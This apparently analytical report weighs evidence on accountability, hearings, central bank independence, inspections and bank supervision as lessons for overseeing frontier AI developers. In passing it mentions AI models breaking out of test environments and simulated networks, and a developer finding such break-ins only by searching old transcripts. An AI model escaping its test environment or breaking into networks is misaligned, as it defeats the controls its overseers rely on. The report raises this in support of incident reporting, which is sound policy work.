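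The first two groups were 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Both showed recency bias, giving harsher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The professionals were no less biased, but they remembered the case more accurately. Almost half of them made no factual mistakes, compared with 8% of the students.

Schillemans had told some people in both groups that someone would assess their judgments, but this made no difference, apparently because some of them missed or ignored the notice. He therefore ran a third experiment with 85 judges and legal professionals, and told some of them that they would have to explain their judgments face to face to peers and professors. Those who were told this took longer, recalled more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes than the rest, but were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other instead of just listing points. Schillemans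 says in the abstract that accountability prevented recency bias, but he reports no test of this.

The third experiment needs repeating, because it was small and followed two failed attempts. If the result holds up, lawmakers should consider who feels accountable. An engineer may never read the clause that requires her company to explain its tests, but she will notice an upcoming meeting with a reviewer who has read her results.

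### Judging the reasoning or the result

In a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers set out the arguments for judging analysts by their reasoning (process accountability) and for judging them by their results (outcome accountability). Supporters of process accountability think it is unfair to blame analysts for events they couldn't foresee, and warn that people will manipulate any score. Managers at H. J. Heinz, for example, received bonuses only when earnings rose, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce a steady increase. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that process reviews turn into rituals in which analysts work on looking rigorous, and that judging results protects dissenters whose unpopular forecasts turn out to be right.

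*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. For ten months, 1,850 people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test, and could revise their estimates as often as they liked. The researchers gave everyone the same 90-minute training, then randomly divided them into three groups.

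The outcome group received scores only for accuracy. In the process group, half of a person's score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the person's written reasons were. The hybrid group received scores for accuracy and process, weighted equally.

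The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. The table gives the scores of each group's averaged forecasts.

| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
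|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On yes-or-no questions, the outcome group scored about the same as someone who always gave a 63% chance to whatever turned out to happen, and the process group about the same as someone who always gave it 59%. The difference between individual forecasters was smaller and depended partly on the measure of accuracy. It appeared only on the later questions, which fits Chang and colleagues' view that people judged on results were freer to experiment and learn.

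In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.411 and people accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. This gap is much larger, but Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups weren't well matched. The people without accountability also received no feedback, which may explain part of the gap.

The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Readers changed a forecast 106 times for every 1,000 times they read its members' reasons, compared with 82 times for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' reasons. Written reasons at an AI developer could similarly help colleagues and officials who had no part in the original tests.

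In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, whose members had the strongest reason to use those methods, was the least accurate. A habit can be a sign of a good forecaster even if rewarding it doesn't produce more good forecasters. Audits of AI developers' procedures could run into the same problem. Even if auditors found that safer developers kept fuller records, a rule that rewarded full records might lead to fuller records without making developers safer. However, Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and a better one might have worked better.

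Their outcome group also had the advantage of getting an accuracy score about three times a month. A regulator of frontier AI won't have feedback that often, because even a careless developer may go for years without a disaster. Some of a developer's judgments can still be checked quickly. Before a release, the invented company could write down how often it expects the model to break into a network if testers have better tools, and an auditor could run that test. A law that required both written reasons and a few such forecasts would resemble the hybrid system, which did nearly as well as the better group on both measures. Tetlock and Mellers expect people to improve their scores by predicting easy things, so the auditor would have to choose the questions.

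### A hearing, a private review and a published report

The table applies Lerner and Tetlock's conditions to three ways of making a developer explain its decisions. The entries are inferences, since the experiments didn't cover these settings.

| Setting | Does the company expect to give reasons before it commits itself? | Are the audience's views unknown? | Does the company respect the audience? |
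|---|---|---|---|
| Televised hearing after an accident | Only in a general way, and it can't undo the release | Rarely, since legislators often announce their views | Often not, if executives think the questions are for the cameras |
| Confidential review before a decision | Yes, unless it has already promised a launch date | Yes, if reviewers keep their opinions to themselves | Yes, if reviewers are fair and know the subject |
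| Published safety report | Only if drafting starts before the decision | Partly, because readers disagree with one another | It depends on the reader |

Hearings do worst, because an executive answering for a release that hurt people has a strong reason to defend it, and defending it publicly may make her more rigid about the next one. The prospect of a hearing could still make her more careful beforehand, as the threat of an audit reduced theft in Java. Hearings also bring out facts and can lead to new laws, and researchers have measured some of their effects on agencies.

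A confidential review can meet all three conditions, and it lets an executive change her mind without public embarrassment. But the second condition holds less well with each review. By the fourth, the company will know what its reviewer likes to read, and staff may write to please her instead of looking for problems. An agency could rotate its reviewers, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

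An agency can keep its reviewers' views hidden and still set the clear standards that Ball and Londoño want. Participants in the experiments didn't know which answer their audience preferred, which is different from not knowing the rules. The agency can publish what evidence it requires for a release without its reviewers saying whether they favor a particular one.

The effect of a published report, including the safety frameworks that some laws require, depends largely on when the company writes it. If staff start after the launch date is fixed, they will probably write a defense of the launch. A report that has to satisfy customers, investors, critics and officials can't simply repeat what one of them believes, which might push the company to consider more objections or to use language too vague for anyone to object to.

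### Companies under competition

Most of these experiments tested individuals on short tasks, with no financial stake in their answers. A release decision can involve hundreds of people and large sums of money, and a company racing a rival will be reluctant to take the extra time that accountable people took in the experiments. Better reasoning also won't stop a release that is profitable because people outside the company would bear most of the damage.

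Executives also answer to investors and customers, and they usually know what those people want. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A reviewer with no power over a release would be competing for influence with investors who can replace the chief executive.

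## Do legislators and governments steer expert bodies well?

The psychology experiments give little reason to expect a televised hearing to improve an executive's reasoning. A hearing can still change what an organization does, because the legislators asking the questions can also change the law. In a typical year, House committees hold about 220 critical hearings on US federal agencies and Senate committees about 80, so political scientists have many cases to study.

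Presidents and ministers can also pressure officials privately or threaten to replace them. The best evidence on this comes from central banks, partly because inflation is much easier to measure than most results of government policy.

### What agencies do after a hearing

After Firestone tire failures killed more than 100 people, Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration until mid-2002 to build a system that uses accident claims to spot defects. The agency fell behind, and in February 2002 a House subcommittee publicly criticized its head. The first part of the system was running nine months later.

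The same legislators also complained that a rule on tire-pressure warnings was late. The agency published one that June, but a court struck it down, and the agency still had no valid rule in September 2004. Meanwhile, the agency fixed the inconsistency in its recall decisions, which no legislator had raised.

Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, uses these cases to show why a single success is weak evidence. He collected 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, meaning complaints about agencies in inspectors' reports, government auditors' lists and the editorials of two national newspapers. He then checked whether Congress held a hearing on each subject within a year, and whether the same kind of complaint about the same agency appeared in the year after that.

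Feinstein matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with a similar one that didn't. The two infractions in each pair came from the same two-year Congress, concerned the same subject (out of 42), and were as close as possible on nine other factors, such as how often newspapers had criticized the agency over the problem and how far the agency's politics were from those of Congress. Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a reduction of 18.5%, or about 47 fewer repeated infractions a year.

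Matching controls only for differences that the researcher measures, and Feinstein had no direct measure of how hard each problem was to fix. Suppose that easy problems recur 20% of the time and hard ones 60%. If 67% of the problems with hearings were easy, compared with 48% of the others, the recurrence rates would be about 33% and 41% even if hearings had no effect. Committees might choose easy problems because they want credit for solving them, but they might instead choose the hardest ones, in which case the true effect would be larger than 18.5%.

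Feinstein also measured complaints, which can stop while a problem continues, for example when a newspaper stops writing about it. For the most politically sensitive infractions, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, which could be due to chance.

Even a real reduction in infractions isn't always an improvement, because some infractions were plain failures, such as waste, but others were disagreements about policy, such as how strictly an agency should enforce a rule. When an agency gives way in a policy disagreement, that shows Congress has influence, but not that the new policy is better.

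### Hearings about money paid by mistake

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, avoided that difficulty by choosing a goal that both parties share, reducing improper payments. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount, such as when Medicare pays for a powered wheelchair without proper authorization. These payments totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022.

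Ban and Hill compared each agency's rate of improper payments with its own average and with other agencies' rates in the same year, so that the result wouldn't be distorted by agencies with consistently high rates or by events that affect every agency, such as a recession. After an agency's officials testified about improper payments, its rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and the rates of individual programs fell by about 0.17 points a year.

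The White House budget office once described a drop of one percentage point in a year in unemployment insurance's improper payment rate as a "success story". The declines after hearings were roughly a tenth as large. In 2021 the main federal highway program made $697 million in improper payments, 1.41% of its spending. Cutting that rate by 0.2 points would reduce improper payments by $99 million, to about $598 million.

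The size of the effect also depends on the method. In one of Ban and Hill's alternative calculations, rates were 1.5 points lower on average in the years after a hearing, a large improvement. In another, which left agencies that had already had a hearing out of the comparison group, they found no clear effect.

The average rate across programs rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, so two decades of hearings, five statutes and a presidential order clearly didn't solve the problem. The rise doesn't show that hearings made the problem worse, because the programs that had to report changed over time and the rate might have risen further without hearings. Part of the problem is hard for any agency to fix. The Treasury's rate, for example, is above 20% because the tax authorities struggle to confirm who is entitled to a tax credit for low earners.

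### Why the rate first goes up

In the year of a hearing, an agency's reported rate was about 0.6 points higher than otherwise expected, though this estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think agencies were finding more of their mistakes rather than making more.

An agency estimates its improper payment rate by checking a sample of the previous year's payments. Suppose 8 in every 100 payments are improper, and hurried staff find 5 of them. After a hearing, the staff check more carefully and find 7. The reported rate rises from 5% to 7%, although the agency is paying people as before.

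Ban and Hill support this reading with the declines in later years and with hearing transcripts in which officials describe greater efforts to find errors. But some of the rise could be real. The health department told Congress in 2016 that tougher requirements can temporarily increase improper payments while everyone adjusts to them. The later declines also may not reflect better payments, because the reported rate would fall if staff simply went back to finding 5 errors in 100 once Congress lost interest.

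Legislators who question AI companies will face the same difficulty. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had a cleaner record. If a committee treats every rise in reported incidents as a failure, companies will have less reason to look for incidents.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Feinstein considers hearings consequential, while Ban and Hill emphasize how little they achieve, but Feinstein measured whether a complaint came back, and Ban and Hill measured how large a known problem remained. If a program with a 5.9% rate improved by 0.17 percentage points a year for five years, the rate would fall by about 14%. That is close to Feinstein's 18.5%, though it takes much longer. In both studies, agencies responded to hearings, but most of what Congress complained about would have turned out the same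 without a hearing.

Both studies probably miss some of the benefit, because an agency may fix a problem to avoid being summoned. But they cover only hearings that committees chose to hold. Feinstein found that committees hold more hearings when their politics are close to those of the full chamber, and he argues that this is because their threat of new legislation is more credible. Extra hearings without a credible threat might achieve less.

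Congress can cut an agency's budget, but it can mostly only threaten an AI developer with embarrassment or a new law, and it hasn't agreed on what an AI law should contain. The investigations that Democrats have promised for 2027 may therefore reveal what AI companies are doing without changing it much, unless the companies think a bill could pass.

### Why governments give up control of interest rates

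Suppose a government promises zero inflation. Employers and workers believe it and agree on wages for the year. If prices then rise unexpectedly, those wages buy less, so labor becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. Say each percentage point of surprise inflation produces $8 billion in benefits. Inflation also does damage, in billions of dollars, equal to the square of the percentage rate, so 4% inflation costs $16 billion. The table shows the net result in billions of dollars.

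| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation is 0% | 0 | −32 |
| Actual inflation is 4% | +16 | −16 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does $16 billion better with 4% inflation than with none, and $1 billion better than with 3% or 5%. Workers and employers can work this out, so they expect 4% and set wages to match. The country then has 4% inflation with no extra jobs and loses $16 billion. It would have avoided that loss if the government had promised zero inflation and everyone had trusted the promise.

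Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best promise to make may not be worth keeping once other people have relied on it. The government in the example doesn't have to be corrupt or foolish to break its promise, since the surprise would create jobs. It can solve the problem by giving control of interest rates to a central bank whose officials don't face elections and can't easily be dismissed.

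*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. It found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment, so voters did not appear to get faster growth in exchange for the higher inflation.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the comparison can't establish cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review for US legislators, argues that independence may be only the immediate reason for low inflation. Where voters hate inflation, for instance, politicians may both create an independent bank and avoid policies that raise prices. The review also questions how researchers turn legal rules into scores, and why they combine periods of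 fixed and floating exchange rates. A country that ties its currency to another's must follow that country's interest rates fairly closely, however independent its own bank is.

### Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve

In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used archives to count contacts between US presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. He found more than 800, according to the University of Maryland, where he works. Richard Nixon had 160 in five years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight.

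Drechsel points out in EconoFact that a president may meet the Fed's chair just to ask about a recession. To separate pressure from ordinary consultation, he started with a known case, Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. He used that episode to identify the pattern that pressure leaves in the economic data and to estimate its effects over the whole period.

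*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, a 2024 working paper by Drechsel, found that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, raised prices by more than 8%. The pressure didn't increase economic activity and may have slightly reduced it. It also raised people's expectations of inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. That fits the theory of time inconsistency, since people who see the Fed give in to a president have reason to expect it to do so again.

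The 8% figure is less certain than it sounds. *Discussion* (Handlan, 2024), a set of conference slides on the working paper, points to the many other shocks of the 1970s, which are hard to separate from Nixon's influence. The slides also explain that the method identifies pressure partly by looking for times when meetings and inflation rose while interest rates fell. The method therefore partly assumes that pressure raises inflation. The more informative results are the size and duration of the increase and the lack of any economic benefit.

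Nixon's pressure also had a different purpose from the hearings on improper payments. At the hearings, legislators from both parties publicly asked agencies to reduce an acknowledged failure, while Nixon wanted a particular decision before an election. Someone could therefore favor the hearings and oppose a president's calls to the central bank without contradiction.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

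President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. No president had fired a governor before. The Justice Department also investigated Jerome Powell, then the chair, over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the investigation's subpoenas, according to Rugaber's *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The department dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

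In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be enough reason to fire her. In October, Trump set up a three-person committee to consider removing her. One member is Kevin Hassett, the adviser who had suggested FDA-style approval for AI models. Cook refused to attend the committee's hearing, and her lawyer described the committee as a cover for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

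Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to replace Powell, took over in May, and the Fed raised interest rates in September even though Trump wanted them lower. In early December its main rate was between 3.75% and 4%, while Trump had called for 1% or lower. One report put inflation at 3.7% (NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026)). Trump and Warsh have spoken several times, but the earlier calls that Trump revealed don't appear in the calendars the Fed publishes (The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026)). These missing records would make it harder to repeat Drechsel's count for this period.

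It is too early to estimate what this pressure has done to prices. The September rate increase shows that the Fed could still act against the president's wishes, but that took resistance from judges and a senator from his own party as well as a law about dismissal. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed* explains that the midterm elections have since given Democrats enough Senate seats to block him from adding allies to the board. In this case, legislators protected an expert body from political pressure.

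### A goal that outsiders can check

Governments and legislatures set the goals of central banks. Congress requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and the Fed interprets stable prices as 2% inflation. Its chair has to report to Congress twice a year. Economists say such a bank can choose its instruments but not its goals. New Zealand went further and wrote its central bank's goals into a contract with the government.

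This arrangement lets legislators judge the bank without knowing how to set interest rates. Anyone can compare inflation of 3.7% with a target of 2%, and other government agencies, not the bank, calculate the inflation figures. A bad year may not be the bank's fault, since a war can raise energy prices. But inflation figures come out every month, so over several years the public can form a fair idea of how well the bank is doing. If the goal were "a healthy economy", the bank could defend almost any decision, and its independence would be much harder to justify.

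No US statute sets a level of risk that AI developers must stay below, and nobody publishes a monthly figure for the danger a model poses. Developers run most of the tests themselves, and readers of the reports that state laws require have no benchmark like the 2% target to judge them against.

A legislature could set narrower goals, such as requiring a developer to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours or to fix a known weakness within a month. An auditor could check both. These goals would cover only a small part of safety, and a developer might neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

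Time inconsistency applies to developers, but it doesn't support leaving them alone. The invented company reassured customers and gave up little when it promised extra safeguards, and it may have been sincere. Now a rival is about to launch, and the company gains by deciding that 6 break-ins in 200 attempts don't count as "reliable". Central bank independence takes a decision away from the party that would benefit from breaking its promise, but developer autonomy would leave the decision with that party.

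The closer parallel is an independent regulator, protected from both the companies and the politicians who want a quick release. But on the day of the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court decided 6–3 that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The Court made an exception for the Fed because of its "unique historical status and role" (Associated Press, 2026, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*). A new AI agency wouldn't have that history, so Congress probably couldn't give its leaders the same protection.

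Congress could still write a narrow goal into law, require published reasons for each decision and let companies or the public challenge those decisions in court. A president could fire the official in charge, but the replacement would have to follow the same statute. The president could not dismiss state regulators, though a governor might pressure them.

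## Does inspecting hazardous industries prevent failures?

Factories, commercial banks and aircraft makers are a better guide than central banks to how an AI developer might respond to inspectors, because they have to make a profit and compete for customers, and other people often suffer when they cut corners. Wills, who wants officials to supervise frontier developers, lists aviation and environmental protection among the fields where governments already supervise companies that know more than the government does.

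Researchers can compare injury counts or smoke measurements at firms with and without inspections. But large banks rarely fail and airliners rarely crash, so much of the evidence on those disasters comes from official inquiries into single cases.

### Random inspections in California

As with the closely monitored departments in Nigeria, simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could mislead, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. A firm's injury rate also usually falls after an unusually bad year, so it can fall after a visit even if the inspection had no effect.

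Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that the agency hadn't picked, matched one to one by industry and region.

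Levine (2012) presented the results to a House subcommittee in testimony with the same title. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their total cost by 26%, so the average remaining injury cost about 18% less. Inspections may therefore have been especially good at preventing serious injuries. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

The team counted workers' compensation claims rather than injuries in the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, which makes injuries seem to rise after a visit. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them for poor records. Hearings on improper payments may have had a similar effect on the errors that agencies reported.

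Inspections didn't seem to drive firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows the estimates Levine gave the subcommittee of how inspections affected firms.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
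| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

These results make large job losses unlikely, but they don't rule out that an inspection reduced a firm's sales by several percent.

Levine estimates very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, at firms with an average of 34 workers. He assumed that all injury costs fell by 26%. If costs fell only by the same percentage as the number of injuries, the saving would be about $83,000.

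The study doesn't count any effect on firms that became more careful because an inspector might visit, so it may understate what inspections achieve. But a Cal/OSHA inspector who found a saw without a guard knew what was wrong and how to fix it, whereas an inspector at an AI developer may find only a disputed test result, with no established rules for how to respond.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

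In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories that might pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

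With the state regulator's help, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

The next table covers one air pollutant, suspended particles. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of what the law allowed.

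| Share of readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors invented readings that put factories just under the legal limit when they were actually over it. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

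Factories with the new audits also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings count for less. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit changed little. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which it had done at about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

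Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers expect that spot checks alone would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still win more business. Lawmakers who copied the spot checks but let companies choose their auditors couldn't count on the same results. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

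Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI because few organizations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Rechecking auditors' results would also be less conclusive. The engineers who did the rechecking in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large gap between their results was suspicious. If one team broke into a simulated network in 6 of 200 attempts and a second team with better tools did so in 30 of 200, the first team might still have been honest.

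### Letting inspectors choose where to look

Gujarat's regulator also inspected factories itself. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

Inspectors who could choose which factories to visit concentrated on those they suspected. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants.

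Random inspections did more good in California than in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the two regulators penalized violations differently. Gujarat's regulator mainly punished extreme violators, so inspecting a factory slightly over the limit had little effect. Cal/OSHA also drew its random sample only from dangerous industries, which may have contributed to the difference.

An AI inspectorate could easily visit every leading developer, so its inspectors would mostly need discretion over what to examine inside each one. A suspicious inspector could then ask for every record of a model reaching the open internet, which a fixed checklist might omit. But the same discretion would let an inspector harass a company that the president disliked. One compromise would be to let inspectors choose what to examine but require a written reason for each choice.

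Inspectors' priorities can also limit the benefit of inspection. Telle found in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that Norwegian plants committed fewer serious violations when threatened with inspection, but their emissions didn't change significantly. He notes that the regulator emphasized institutional requirements over emissions.

The effect of an inspection also depends on how much it costs to comply. American plants cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after a Clean Air Act inspection, and industries that could cut emissions cheaply responded more strongly (Hanna and Oliva, 2010, *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*). If AI developers behave the same way, an inspector will find it easier to get a company to test for another week than to abandon a model it has spent a billion dollars training.

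### Warnings and fines

In a study of American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine reduced violations across a whole state by about two thirds in the following year. Penalties that didn't involve money, such as letters, had no detectable effect.

Most of that reduction came from plants that hadn't been fined. They responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because they now believed the regulator would fine them too. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about a fine within hours.

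A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty is larger than what the company gains by breaking the rule, as in the earlier example of the $3 million precaution. The water pollution study suggests that a regulator who only writes letters may achieve little, but it doesn't show how large a fine would have to be to deter an AI developer.

### What extra supervision does to banks

Bank supervisors spend more time at large and risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look as if it caused the risk.

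Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's regional structure. The Fed assigns banks to 12 districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be among the five largest in one district but rank much lower in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that banks in a district's top five received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

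In the 2019 revision of their paper, Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks' rates of bad loans were 15 to 25% lower on average, and their earnings were steadier. The difference was greater in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage to everyone else. There was no sign of lower profits or significantly slower growth at the top-ranked banks.

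The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours made a bank's earnings 9 to 10% less volatile. They compare this to the safety gained by raising the bank's capital, its cushion against losses, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

Hirtle and colleagues worked for the New York Fed, which itself supervises banks. Banks also aren't randomly assigned to be large in their district, and one that dominates its region may face weaker competition and have less need to take risks. Matching can remove some of these differences, but the researchers accept that others may remain.

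Studies of supervisory offices that moved or closed also found that lenders took more risk afterward. In 1983 the agency that examined savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, two Federal Reserve economists, found that the lenders the office oversaw then had fewer examinations and took more risks. An oil and property bust hit the same region later in the decade, so the economists had to separate its effects from the move's. Hirtle and colleagues also cite two studies of other office closures, after which nearby banks took more risk and earned less.

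Hirtle and colleagues can't tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. They suggest that a bank's own risk managers may have more influence when supervisors ask about risk. The tester who doubted the 3% result at the invented AI company might gain influence in the same way. Supervisors can also tell one bank about good practices they have seen at another, and this would be useful among AI developers that keep their methods secret.

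One finding they cite counts against letting companies choose their overseer. American banks can change supervisors by switching between state and national charters, and those that switch typically get a better rating from the new supervisor. Some may have deserved it, but supervisors competing to be lenient would produce the same pattern. Ball recognizes this danger in his own proposal for AI, as do Hadfield and Clark in theirs.

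### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had noticed many of its problems. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When customers learned about the losses, they withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the next month. Michael Barr, who led it, reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed first.

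Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were also slow to use tougher measures. Bank supervisors usually begin with confidential warnings and can escalate to public orders, fines or limits on growth, as Hirtle and colleagues describe. In this case, they spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement about the bank's poor risk management and never finished it. Barr criticized a culture in which staff kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus instead of acting. He also blamed the Fed for weakening its requirements for banks of that size after Congress changed the law in 2018.

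The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervision didn't keep up. An AI developer can change even faster, because it can release a much more capable model within months. Supervisors who need three annual examinations to decide a problem is serious could easily be judging a model the company no longer sells.

This failure is compatible with the finding that supervision makes banks safer on average, but it shows that inside access isn't enough. A law could require AI developers to fix a serious problem by a set date or stop the activity that caused it, unless a senior official signed a written extension. Officials would then have to explain why they had let a problem continue, which might counter their tendency to wait for more evidence. If the date were too early, companies might stop useful work over minor faults.

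### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so this was a case of prior approval. But American law lets the agency delegate much of the certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

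In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a flight simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems.

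The same report described strong commercial pressure. Airbus was selling a competing plane, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for MAX pilots. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

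The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, so the FAA didn't examine it closely. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but key FAA engineers said they hadn't known about that.

The FAA learned after the first crash that the design was dangerous. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and a second plane crashed.

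Looking only at a disaster can make the arrangements behind it seem worse than they were. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, during which flying became much safer. Delegation also addresses a gap in expertise. Boeing's engineers understood its planes better than the FAA's staff did, and AI developers' engineers likewise understand their systems better than a regulator's staff do. But their employer can punish them for reporting bad news. A legislature that wanted to use developers' own staff as reviewers could let them report directly to an agency and require the agency's consent before the company dismissed or demoted them.

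### Which inspections worked

The table compares the cases on who controlled the reviewer, what happened after a finding, and how often harm occurred.

| Case | Who chose and paid the reviewer | What usually followed a bad finding | How often harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | The state | The firm had to correct the violation | Often |
| Gujarat, old audits | The factory | Little, because auditors hid most violations | Continuously |
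| Gujarat, new audits | Researchers, using a central fund | Heavy penalties for the worst polluters | Continuously |
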